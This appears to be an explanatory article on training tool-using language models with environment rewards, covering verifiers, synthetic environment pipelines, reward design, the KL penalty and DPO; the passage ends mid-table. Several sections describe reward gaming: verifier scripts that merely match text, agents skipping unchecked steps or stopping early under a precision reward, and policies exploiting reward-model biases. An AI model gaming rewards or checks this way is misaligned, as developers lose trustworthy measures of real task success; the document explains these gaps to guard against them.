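# Reinforcement Learning from Environment Rewards for Tool-Using Language Models

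## What is trained, and on what signal?

Reinforcement learning from environment rewards trains a language model to carry out tasks with tools. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour that led to success more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct steps in advance. Developers use the method for models that fix software, search the web or operate a computer. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a paper on training a coding agent inside the software that its users run, calls it the "dominant recipe" for agents that write code or work at a command line.

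A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. On its own, the model only produces text. A tool is a program that acts on some of that text, such as a search engine, a Python interpreter or a command line. The code that connects the model to its tools is called the harness, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. Training changes the model's weights but not the harness, which is ordinary code, although some developers vary the harness on purpose. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model under several harnesses so that it does not come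 to depend on the quirks of one.

### The tool loop

An attempt starts with a prompt that contains the task and a description of each available tool. The model generates text, which may include reasoning, and at some point writes a tool call in a fixed format. *Agentic RL*, Wolfe's overview of training methods, describes how this works in Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights. One special marker opens the call and another closes it. When the model produces the closing marker, generation stops. The harness reads the tool's name and arguments from between the markers, runs the tool, and adds the output to the context, which is the text the model receives as input. Generation then resumes, and every later token depends partly on text the model did not write.

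The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, calls a command that submits its work, or reaches a cap on the number of calls. One full attempt, from prompt to final result, is an *episode* (also called a rollout or trajectory). A *turn* is one stretch of model output within an episode, usually ending in a tool call or a final answer. The text a tool returns is an *observation*.

Error messages are useful observations too. In ToRL, a system that Wolfe describes for training models to solve maths problems with Python, the harness returns the last line of the error when code fails, so that the model can fix the code on its next try. Tools can also make lasting changes to the environment, such as editing a file or deleting a database row. Each episode therefore needs its own isolated copy of the environment, typically a container (a sealed-off miniature computer), so that one attempt's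 changes don't affect another.

### An example: fixing a bug

Suppose an agent gets a bug report, "exporting an empty table crashes the program", and a copy of the program's repository. It can run shell commands, edit files and submit its changes. This invented example follows the set-up in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), which trained an agent on thousands of real GitHub issues.

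In one possible episode, the agent searches the repository for the word "export", and the observation is a list of files. It opens one, reads the code, and edits a function to handle the case of zero rows. It then runs the program on an empty table, sees that it exits without an error, and submits the change. A *verifier*, the program that computes the reward, then runs tests that the agent never saw. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets no partial reward for steps such as finding the right file.

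Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model with the same bug report produces a different episode each time. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two pass. In some of the six failures, the agent edited the wrong file. In others, it stopped the crash but wrote out a file with no header row, which one of the hidden tests catches. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. (Eight attempts is realistic, since Golubev and colleagues sampled ten per task.) In the simplest form of the method, the training algorithm receives only these rewards and the text of the eight episodes, and neither marks the turn at which a failed attempt went wrong.

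### Policy, reward and objective

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for this. The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over its next output, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. In the formulation of Golubev and colleagues, an action $a_t$ is everything that the model writes in turn $t$, and the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ contains all actions and observations so far. The first observation, $o_0$, is the bug report. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole action is a product over its tokens:

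$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k})$$

Here $a_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the action and $a_{t,<k}$ are the tokens before it. To make an edit more likely, training has to make its tokens more likely.

Write $\tau$ for an episode and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. The quantity that training tries to increase is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

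that is, the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce, and in practice over many tasks as well. When the reward is always 0 or 1, $J$ is simply the probability that an attempt succeeds. For the empty-table bug, the eight attempts give an estimate of 2/8, or 0.25. It is a rough one: a policy that solves the task one time in ten, or one time in two, could quite easily produce two passes out of eight.

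How can anyone raise $J$ by adjusting weights? Ordinary neural network training works backwards from an error through a chain of differentiable calculations. A shell command and a test suite are not differentiable, so that route is closed. What helps is the way in which the probability of an episode of $T$ turns splits up:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(o_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

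Only the middle factor, the model's own output, depends on the weights. The last factor describes how the environment responds. So an algorithm can sample episodes and use their rewards to raise the probability of the actions in the better ones, without a formula for what the shell or the tests do. PPO and GRPO, the two best-known algorithms for this, differ mainly in how they calculate what counts as better.

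### One decision or many

Reinforcement learning was used on language models for years before it involved tools, mostly on tasks with one prompt, one response, and one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, defines the contrast with tool use in terms of the Markov decision process. This is the standard mathematical description of a sequence of choices, made up of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A single answer is a special case with only one step. Tool use needs a fuller version, the *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only observations of the state. The table follows the survey's comparison, with an example added.

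| | Single answer | Tool use | The empty-table bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | The prompt | The environment, which changes as the agent acts | All files and running processes |
| Input to the model | The whole state | Observations | The bug report and the output of each command |
| Action | A complete response | Text or a tool call, at every step | A search, an edit, a test run, submitting |
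| What follows an action | The end, with certainty | A new state, drawn from a probability distribution | A changed file, or a printout |
| Number of steps | 1 | More than 1 | 5 in the episode above, often dozens |
| Objective | $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)]$ | The probability that the hidden tests pass |

The discount factor $\gamma$ in the general objective makes later rewards count for less. Golubev and colleagues add up the rewards from all steps without discounting. Since every step before the last has zero reward, the sum equals the final reward, $R(\tau)$.

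Whether a single answer is one step depends on what you count as an action. Wolfe counts each token, so a proof of a thousand tokens is a thousand steps. But nothing uncertain happens between those steps, since each one appends the chosen token to the text, and the model's input is the complete state. Golubev and colleagues call this a degenerate form of multi-turn interaction because the environment gives no feedback along the way. The problem changes when something outside the model responds between actions and could have responded differently, not when the answer simply gets longer.

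This distinction is also easy to confuse with the one between human preferences and checked results. Zhang and colleagues label the one-step case "preference-based", but they include in it training on maths answers that a rule marks right or wrong, where a model can learn from a checked reward without using a tool.

The task is partially observable because the repository may hold thousands of files, while the context contains only what the agent's commands have printed. An agent that never opens the export module has to guess at its contents. *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools through code, splits the state into the environment and a record of the interactions between agent, tools and user, and its verifier can use both. The environment is enough to verify a bug fix, since the hidden tests run on the files, but a verifier for an agent that handles customer requests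 might need to check both the database and what the agent told the customer.

Reading a file therefore earns no reward itself but improves the choice of a later edit, a kind of value that doesn't exist in single-answer tasks. The model has to learn this from a single reward at the end of the episode. Golubev and colleagues list this delay among the main difficulties of their setting, along with episodes of dozens of steps, contexts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and tests that are slow to run and sometimes give inconsistent results.

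### From simulated robots to coding agents

PPO predates the large language models it now trains. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternated between collecting experience in an environment and running several rounds of optimisation on that experience. They used Atari games and simulated robots, and the robot policy was a network with two layers of 64 units. OpenAI applied PPO to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Each episode there consisted of a customer's prompt, one response and a score from a reward model (a network trained on people's judgements of which outputs are better). DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict future reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer's reward with the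 average reward for a group of answers to the same question. The rewards in that paper still came from a trained reward model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) replaced the reward model with fixed rules for maths, code and logic, such as checking whether the final answer matches the known one or whether the program passes its test cases. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training still rewarded single answers. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. Earlier tool-using models such as Toolformer and ToolLLM had learned largely from supervised examples (*Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, 2026). Within months of R1, researchers combined this kind of reinforcement learning with tool use. In March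 2025, Jin, Zeng and colleagues trained models to query a search engine in Search-R1, and in August Golubev and colleagues trained models to work in code repositories. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar projects, including ComputerRL, for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface.

### After pretraining and fine-tuning

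Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. Pretraining first teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses. Coding models now often get an additional "midtraining" stage soon after pretraining, because ordinary pretraining text contains almost no records of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) names four recent models, including GLM-5 and Composer 2, whose developers added a midtraining stage with hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agent episodes.

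Fine-tuning comes first because the policy has to succeed now and then before reinforcement learning can make success more frequent. If all eight attempts at the empty-table bug fail, their rewards are identical, and a method that compares them learns nothing. Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and often failed only because it wrote badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on their 7,249 training tasks, kept the 6,548 episodes that passed the tests (roughly one in eleven), and fine-tuned the model on those. This raised its score to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. The fine-tuning step used the environment's tests only as a filter and discarded the failed attempts, while reinforcement learning also uses failures, by making the actions in them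 less likely.

Supervised fine-tuning is not strictly necessary. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without it because it hypothesized that human examples would narrow the range of approaches the model tried, and ToRL also starts directly from a pretrained model. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero's pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning served to select the good ones.

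## Where do environment rewards come from?

Every environment reward comes from a verifier that someone prepared before training. The verifier scores thousands of episodes without human review, and training moves the policy towards whatever earns reward. A verifier can check only what an episode produces. It can run the code from a bug fix or look up a booking in a database, but after a search it has only the answer to check.

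### What verifiers check and what they miss

The two kinds of hidden test in the bug-fixing example have standard names. *Fail-to-pass* tests, such as one that exports a table with no rows, fail on the original code and must pass after the agent's change. *Pass-to-pass* tests, such as the existing tests for ordinary tables, pass on the original code and must still pass after the change.

The fail-to-pass tests usually come from the pull request, the set of changes a human developer made to fix the bug. The developer wrote the tests with that particular fix in mind, so they may reject a good fix because it lacks an error message that the bug report never mentions, or accept a bad one because they don't check part of the reported problem. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns GitHub pull requests into training environments on a very large scale, and lists mismatches between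 tests and task descriptions among the flaws that remain.

If the task is to change records or files, the verifier can compare the state of the environment before and after the episode. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated personal computers (WildAWM) with websites, messaging services and files. In one task, an audio-visual technician needs a surge protector. The agent has to confirm in a chat thread that the order is approved, save a ranked shortlist, put the best product in a shopping cart, write a note and message a colleague. Four scripts check the shortlist, the cart, the note and the message, and all four must pass. No script checks the first step, because reading a chat doesn't change the environment's state, so an agent that skipped it would earn the same reward.

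An agent can also earn the reward from a state check by doing nothing if the desired state already holds at the start. WildAWM's pipeline runs each verifier on the untouched computer and rejects the task if the check passes.

Search tasks end in a short answer, which the verifier compares with a stored one. Exact matching would reject "J. S. Bach" where the stored answer is "Johann Sebastian Bach", so a language model often decides whether the two agree, and the reward then depends on that model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes this problem in evaluation, where scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions, changed with both the judge model and its prompt. A match also doesn't show whether the agent found the answer or remembered it from pretraining, and, as *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) points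 out, a mismatch doesn't show whether the search failed or the model failed to use what it found.

Format rules apply to the tool call itself, and typically reject calls to tools that don't exist or calls whose arguments don't fit the tool's specification. These checks take little compute and are rarely wrong, but a call can pass them and still be useless.

Programs can't check some results, such as the quality of a drawing or a report, so developers give a model judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and use its verdict as the reward. According to *GLM-5*, rules are precise but cover only what someone can write as a rule, while judges that write out an evaluation cover more but score less consistently. Judges can also be suggestible. While building tasks, Wang and colleagues tell WildAWM's judge that an episode's outcome was the opposite of what the verifier reported, and ask it to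 investigate again. They keep the task only if the judge returns to the verifier's verdict.

Even a sensible judge may not help the policy learn. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes an environment where a model writes code to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even when the drawing had no recognisable bird. The developers added a visual judge, but its scores gave that model too little to learn from.

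### GLM-5's three pipelines

Writing environments by hand is slow, so developers now have language models do most of it. GLM-5's team built pipelines for software, terminal and search tasks.

The software pipeline starts from real issues and the pull requests that resolved them. Rules and language models filter out poor issue descriptions. The team sorts the rest into bug fixes, new features, refactoring and other work, and addresses the mismatch problem by adding any requirements a solution must meet to be consistent with the tests. A framework called RepoLaunch then works out how to install each repository, builds a working environment and generates the commands that run the tests. Because test output differs between programming languages, a language model writes code to parse it. The parsed results show which tests are fail-to-pass and which are pass-to-pass. The team built over 10,000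 environments this way, from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages.

Terminal tasks, such as configuring a server from the command line, have no pull request to supply the tests, so models have to write both the task and its verifier. In one version of the pipeline, a language model drafts new tasks from a set of real ones, and an agent turns each draft into a task description, a container and test scripts. Another agent then revises the result until the container builds reliably, the tests match the description and there are no obvious shortcuts to passing. The other version starts from web pages about code. A coding agent writes a task based on a page, runs a validation script and revises its work until it passes. This method uses few resources, but an agent that misunderstands the page can build the same mistake into both the task and the tests.

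For search, the team collected more than two million web pages that an early search agent had visited. A language model extracted people, places and other entities from them, together with the relations between them, to form a graph. The pipeline picks fairly obscure entities, follows several links outwards, and turns each resulting patch of the graph into a question. An invented example would be "Which architect designed the library where the translator of this poet's first book worked?" The questions then go through three filters:

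1. A model without tools tries each question eight times. If it gets the answer right even once, the question goes, since memory or a lucky guess might be enough.
2. An early agent with basic search and browsing tools tries the question. If it finds the answer within a few steps, the question is too easy.
3. A verification agent checks the stored answer, along with the other answers that the early agent proposed, against the evidence. It rejects questions with more than one valid answer, inconsistent evidence or a wrong stored answer.

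The last filter matters most for the reward. If a question has two correct answers and the verifier accepts only one, training will penalize some correct episodes.

### SWE-Universe: an agent that writes the verifier

To create far more software environments, Chen and colleagues trained an agent to write the verifiers. They began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and kept about a million, dropping very large changes and those without tests. A language model splits each pull request into a test patch and a fix patch. The agent applies the test patch, installs whatever the repository needs and writes a script called `evaluation.sh`. The script's exit code, the number that any program returns when it ends, is zero for a pass and anything else for a fail. This convention works for every programming language.

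Two tools let the agent switch the repository between its buggy and fixed states. The script must fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one. If it doesn't, the agent revises it, for up to 100 turns. On pull requests held out for testing, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

But a script can meet that condition without running any of the program, by searching the source files for a line that the human fix added. Such a verifier would reject a correct fix that was written differently and accept a broken program that contained that line. A language model therefore inspects each script while the agent is working and rejects those that only match text. The problem is common even with strong models. On a test set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two states in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed this inspection.

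The full run produced 807,693 environments from almost 53,000 repositories. That is about eighty times as many as GLM-5's software pipeline produced, but the tests are held to a looser standard. The script as a whole must fail before the fix and pass after it, but it need not include pass-to-pass tests, so how well it catches side effects depends on which tests the agent chose to run. Chen and colleagues also built a quality judge to find ambiguous tasks and misaligned tests, and it reached 79% accuracy against human labels.

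### Agent World Model: synthetic apps and a graded reward

Online shops and booking systems don't come with tests the way code repositories do, and few companies would let a partly trained agent make thousands of practice orders. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to write such services from scratch. Its system, Agent World Model, is the predecessor of WildAWM.

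The pipeline expands 100 popular website names into 1,000 scenarios, keeping those in which users create and change records. It writes ten tasks for each scenario before any software exists, and the tasks determine what the software must contain. For instance, a task about cancelling an order requires an orders table with a status column. GPT-5 uses the tasks to generate a database, sample records, a set of tools and the code behind them. For each task, it also writes a function that compares the database before and after an episode. When a component crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.

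When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments written this way, it found at least one bug in 74 of them and judged 14% of the tasks to be blocked. Because of such bugs, a model judge gives the final verdict, using both the output of the checking function and the record of the episode. Wang and colleagues give an example of why each is needed. In one episode, the agent tried to create a routine and the database looked the same before and after, so the checking function alone would have reported a failure. The record of tool calls showed that the task had succeeded. In another, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. The calls succeeded, so a judge with only the transcript could have accepted the result, but the database showed that the intended event had not changed.

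The judge's verdict becomes a reward as follows:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the task is complete} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it is partially complete} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A malformed tool call ends the episode immediately with a reward of −1. This makes a malformed call worse than failing the task with valid calls, and ending the episode early saves time. With the penalty, malformed calls soon became rare and the average episode took about 27% less time. Without it, the error rate was still above 20% after 50 updates, and task completion levelled off below 40%.

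The format rules may have hurt performance. They require at least one successful tool call in any multi-turn episode, so the policy never learns that it should sometimes call no tool. On the hallucination part of BFCLv3, a tool-calling benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the format reward caused the drop. The scores of the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter models barely changed.

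They also compared the combined verifier with each of its halves. On BFCLv3 overall, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 after training with the combination, 60.0 with code alone and 55.5 with the judge alone. The combination was best or tied for best at every model size and on every benchmark. The paper calls the judge alone the weakest option, but for the 14-billion-parameter model, the judge beat code on all three benchmarks. The code-only version gave no partial credit, so some of the combination's advantage may come from its partial credit of 0.1 rather than from better verdicts.

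To test the judge's reliability, the team had several models grade the same 100 episodes five times each. GPT-5.1 gave at least one dissenting verdict on 9.2% of the episodes, compared with 23.7% for Qwen3.5, an open-weight model.

WildAWM uses far fewer tasks, only 341, but checks them much more heavily. Agents built from several models and harnesses attempt each task six times. The pipeline accepts a task only if at least one attempt succeeds and the verifier program and two kinds of model judge agree on all six. Wang and colleagues tested these checks by removing one at a time and fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on the resulting data. With all the checks in place, the model's average score on four sets of test tasks rose from 22.3% before training to 31.9%. Without the agreement requirement, it reached only 22.6%, losing nearly all of the gain. This experiment used supervised fine-tuning,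 where a faulty verifier lets bad examples into the data. In reinforcement learning, a faulty verifier also sets the reward, so I expect at least as much damage, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Outcome alone, or extra terms?

The bug-fixing example used a bare outcome reward of 1 or 0. Many developers add other terms. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on models that use tools to examine images, gives the general form:

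$$R(\tau) = r(\tau) + \lambda_f\, r_{\text{fmt}}(\tau) + \lambda_t\, w(q)\, r_{\text{tool}}(\tau) - \lambda_n\, n(\tau)$$

$r$ is the outcome reward, $r_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards correct format, and $r_{\text{tool}}$ rewards tool use, with a weight $w(q)$ that can depend on the question. The last term penalizes each of the $n$ tool calls. The $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts.

The main argument for extra terms is that success can be too rare to learn from. According to the summary in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, ToolRL (2025), an early study of rewards for tool use, found that rewarding only the final outcome gave the agent too little signal to improve its choice of tools. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), which studies agents that must recover from tool failures, 38% of the training tasks gave every attempt the same reward when there was no partial credit. This happens, for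 example, when all eight attempts at the empty-table bug fail.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Its agents write programs that train small machine-learning models, as in a Kaggle competition. The reward rises in steps: 0.1 for format, 0.3 for a valid submission, and further amounts for beating the median and for reaching bronze, silver and gold. The alternative gave 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold, with nothing in between. With the stepped reward, a 30-billion-parameter model won medals on six of only 22 test tasks (27.3%), against three (13.6%) with the alternative. The comparison also favors the stepped reward because gold is the hardest target. A single reward for winning any medal might have done much better than the alternative tested.

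WildAWM offers a fairer test. Its reward is 1 for success, and a failed episode earns up to 0.1 in proportion to the checks it passed. A malformed call gets a format penalty of −1. The 35-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4 over eight benchmarks with the full reward, 51.2 without the partial credit, and 52.2 without the format penalty. But the model did better on four of the eight benchmarks without the format penalty, and on three without the partial credit. Skipping the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning lowered the average by 5.3 points, more than either change to the reward.

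Extra reward terms can also teach the policy the wrong behavior. In *ASTRA* (2026), a task has $n$ sub-tasks, and the agent solves $\hat{n}$ of them using $c$ tool calls. Recall is $\hat{n}/n$, the share of the task completed, and precision is roughly $\hat{n}/c$, the number of sub-tasks solved per call. An agent that solves one of four sub-tasks with a single call and then stops has perfect precision. When the reward was precision alone, the number of turns per episode dropped sharply. ASTRA instead uses the F1 score, $2pr/(p+r)$, where $p$ is precision and $r$ is recall. Under this reward, the agent that stops early scores 0.4, and an agent that solves all four sub-tasks with six calls scores 0.8.

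Another safeguard is to make the extra reward conditional on the result. In *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), an episode can earn a bonus for good reasoning only if the final answer is correct. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to plan tool calls and run some of them in parallel, rewards well-organised plans under a similar condition. A plan can be consistent and still leave out a tool the task needs. Removing the condition reduced success on ToolBench, one of *ParaAgent*'s two benchmarks, more than any other change tested.

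*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* rewards only correct outcomes, with no extra terms, and selects training examples for which a tool's output changes whether the model succeeds. Using the tool then raises the reward without a separate bonus. Chen and colleagues also kept a pass-or-fail reward and, before training, removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model. Partial credit and task selection largely address the same problem, a shortage of informative episodes. Selection has the advantage of leaving the definition of success unchanged, but it works only if there are enough tasks that the model sometimes solves.

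### A common interface and separate sandboxes

An environment also has to connect to the training program, and for a long time each pairing needed its own code. OpenEnv, an open-source project, provides a common interface. The training program calls `reset()` to start an episode and `step()` to submit an action, which returns an observation, a reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. It can also call `state()` to inspect the episode. The environment's developer defines what counts as an action, an observation and a state, and packages the environment in a container that others can run. Some environments also offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe and call tools, so the same tools work outside training.

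OpenEnv does not standardise the task or the reward, so each environment's author decides what the agent can observe and what counts as done. An action is a five-letter guess in OpenEnv's Wordle environment, and might be moving a meeting in a calendar environment. The author's decisions can greatly affect how often agents succeed. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in Calendar Gym, an environment by the company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar identifiers, and about 40% when it described the same calendars in ordinary language.

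Each attempt needs its own copy of the environment. Each update in Agent World Model uses 64 tasks with 16 attempts each, so 1,024 copies run at once, every one with its own server and database. If two attempts at "cancel my latest order" shared a database, then once the first had cancelled the order, the second would find nothing left to cancel or would cancel an older order by mistake. The before-and-after comparison would mix up the changes from both, and the difference between their rewards would be a poor measure of which attempt was better. Live services can't provide a fresh copy for every attempt, and their content changes over time. Starting so many copies is slow, so Wang and colleagues prepare the next batch of environments while still updating the weights on the current batch.

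## How does this differ from training on preference data?

Preference training relies on people's opinions of a model's outputs rather than tests of what those outputs do when run. If the empty-table bug had no hidden tests, a developer could still compare two of the agent's patches and pick the better one. OpenAI used thousands of such choices to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

### From choices to a reward

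The standard way to train on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, usually PPO, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

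Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to the score of every patch for the same bug would not change the predicted choices. A preference between two patches therefore gives no information about whether either works, and two broken patches can still form a valid pair.

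The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Training adjusts this model, $r_\phi$, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

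$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ then trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first part is the expected reward from earlier, with the reward model in place of the tests. The second part is the *KL penalty*.

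### The KL penalty, and why some developers drop it

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

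In practice, the training program subtracts $\beta$ times this log ratio from each answer's score. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is 100 times as likely as under the reference policy loses about 0.46.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The first is that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. If reviewers slightly preferred patches with thorough comments, for example, the reward model would learn that bias, which does little harm while the patches resemble the ones the reviewers saw. But a policy trained against this model for long enough may start adding far too many comments, and the reward model has no examples of reviewers rejecting such patches. The penalty discourages the policy from moving that far from the text the reward model was trained on. The second reason is to preserve diversity, since without a penalty the policy can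 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

A test suite runs unusual patches the same way it runs familiar ones, so it doesn't become less accurate as patches get stranger, although it can have gaps that a policy may find. This weakens the accuracy argument for the penalty, which also holds back the changes that training is meant to produce. GLM-5's team removed the penalty from the reasoning stage of training "to accelerate RL improvement". This stage covers maths, science, code and problems that the model solves with tools, and every reward is either right or wrong. Judge models decide some of these rewards, so the team was willing to go without the penalty even where a program didn't do all the checking.

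The argument from diversity still holds, though, and Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, found a case where it mattered. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps and unit tests check the final state. There were only 90 training tasks, and the agent attempted each one 32 times before each of 90 updates. Runs with and without a very light penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$) learned at nearly the same pace until about update 70. Then the unpenalized policy collapsed in entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Its score on the development tasks stalled at 81.6%, while the penalized run reached 87.3%. On the main test set, the unpenalized run scored 7.0 points lower. Each setting was run once.

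Pu and colleagues suggest that others can drop the penalty because they have plenty of fresh tasks and don't revisit each one dozens of times. In an earlier comparison on AppWorld, *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) found that the penalty had almost no effect, with GRPO scoring 58.0% with it and 59.0% without it. How often each task is repeated may therefore matter more than whether a program or a person supplies the reward.

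### DPO: training on the pairs directly

RLHF needs a reward model and a reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither. It starts from the penalized objective above, whose best possible policy for any reward $r$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

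This is the reference policy with good answers scaled up and bad ones scaled down. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a formula for the probability of a choice in terms of the policy itself. Fitting that formula to the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

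$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log ratios $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$ measure how much more likely the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ have become since training began. Each log ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as an implicit reward. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into the predicted probability of the recorded choice, and the loss falls as that probability rises.

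The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy must move from the reference model to fit the same preference data. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred patch and halved that of the rejected one. The predicted probability that the preferred patch is chosen is then 80% with $\beta = 1$, but only 53% with $\beta = 0.1$.

Each update pushes up the probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate into producing nonsense. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

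DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, and it did at least as well in the original experiments on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) places DPO outside the family of PPO and GRPO because it replaces the expected reward $J(\theta)$ with another objective. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that no theory guarantees how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls. But DPO can train on answers written by any model, so it can use preference pairs collected months earlier.

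### The same bug under each method

The table compares the usual form of each method on the empty-table bug.

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO on a fixed set of pairs | Environment reward |
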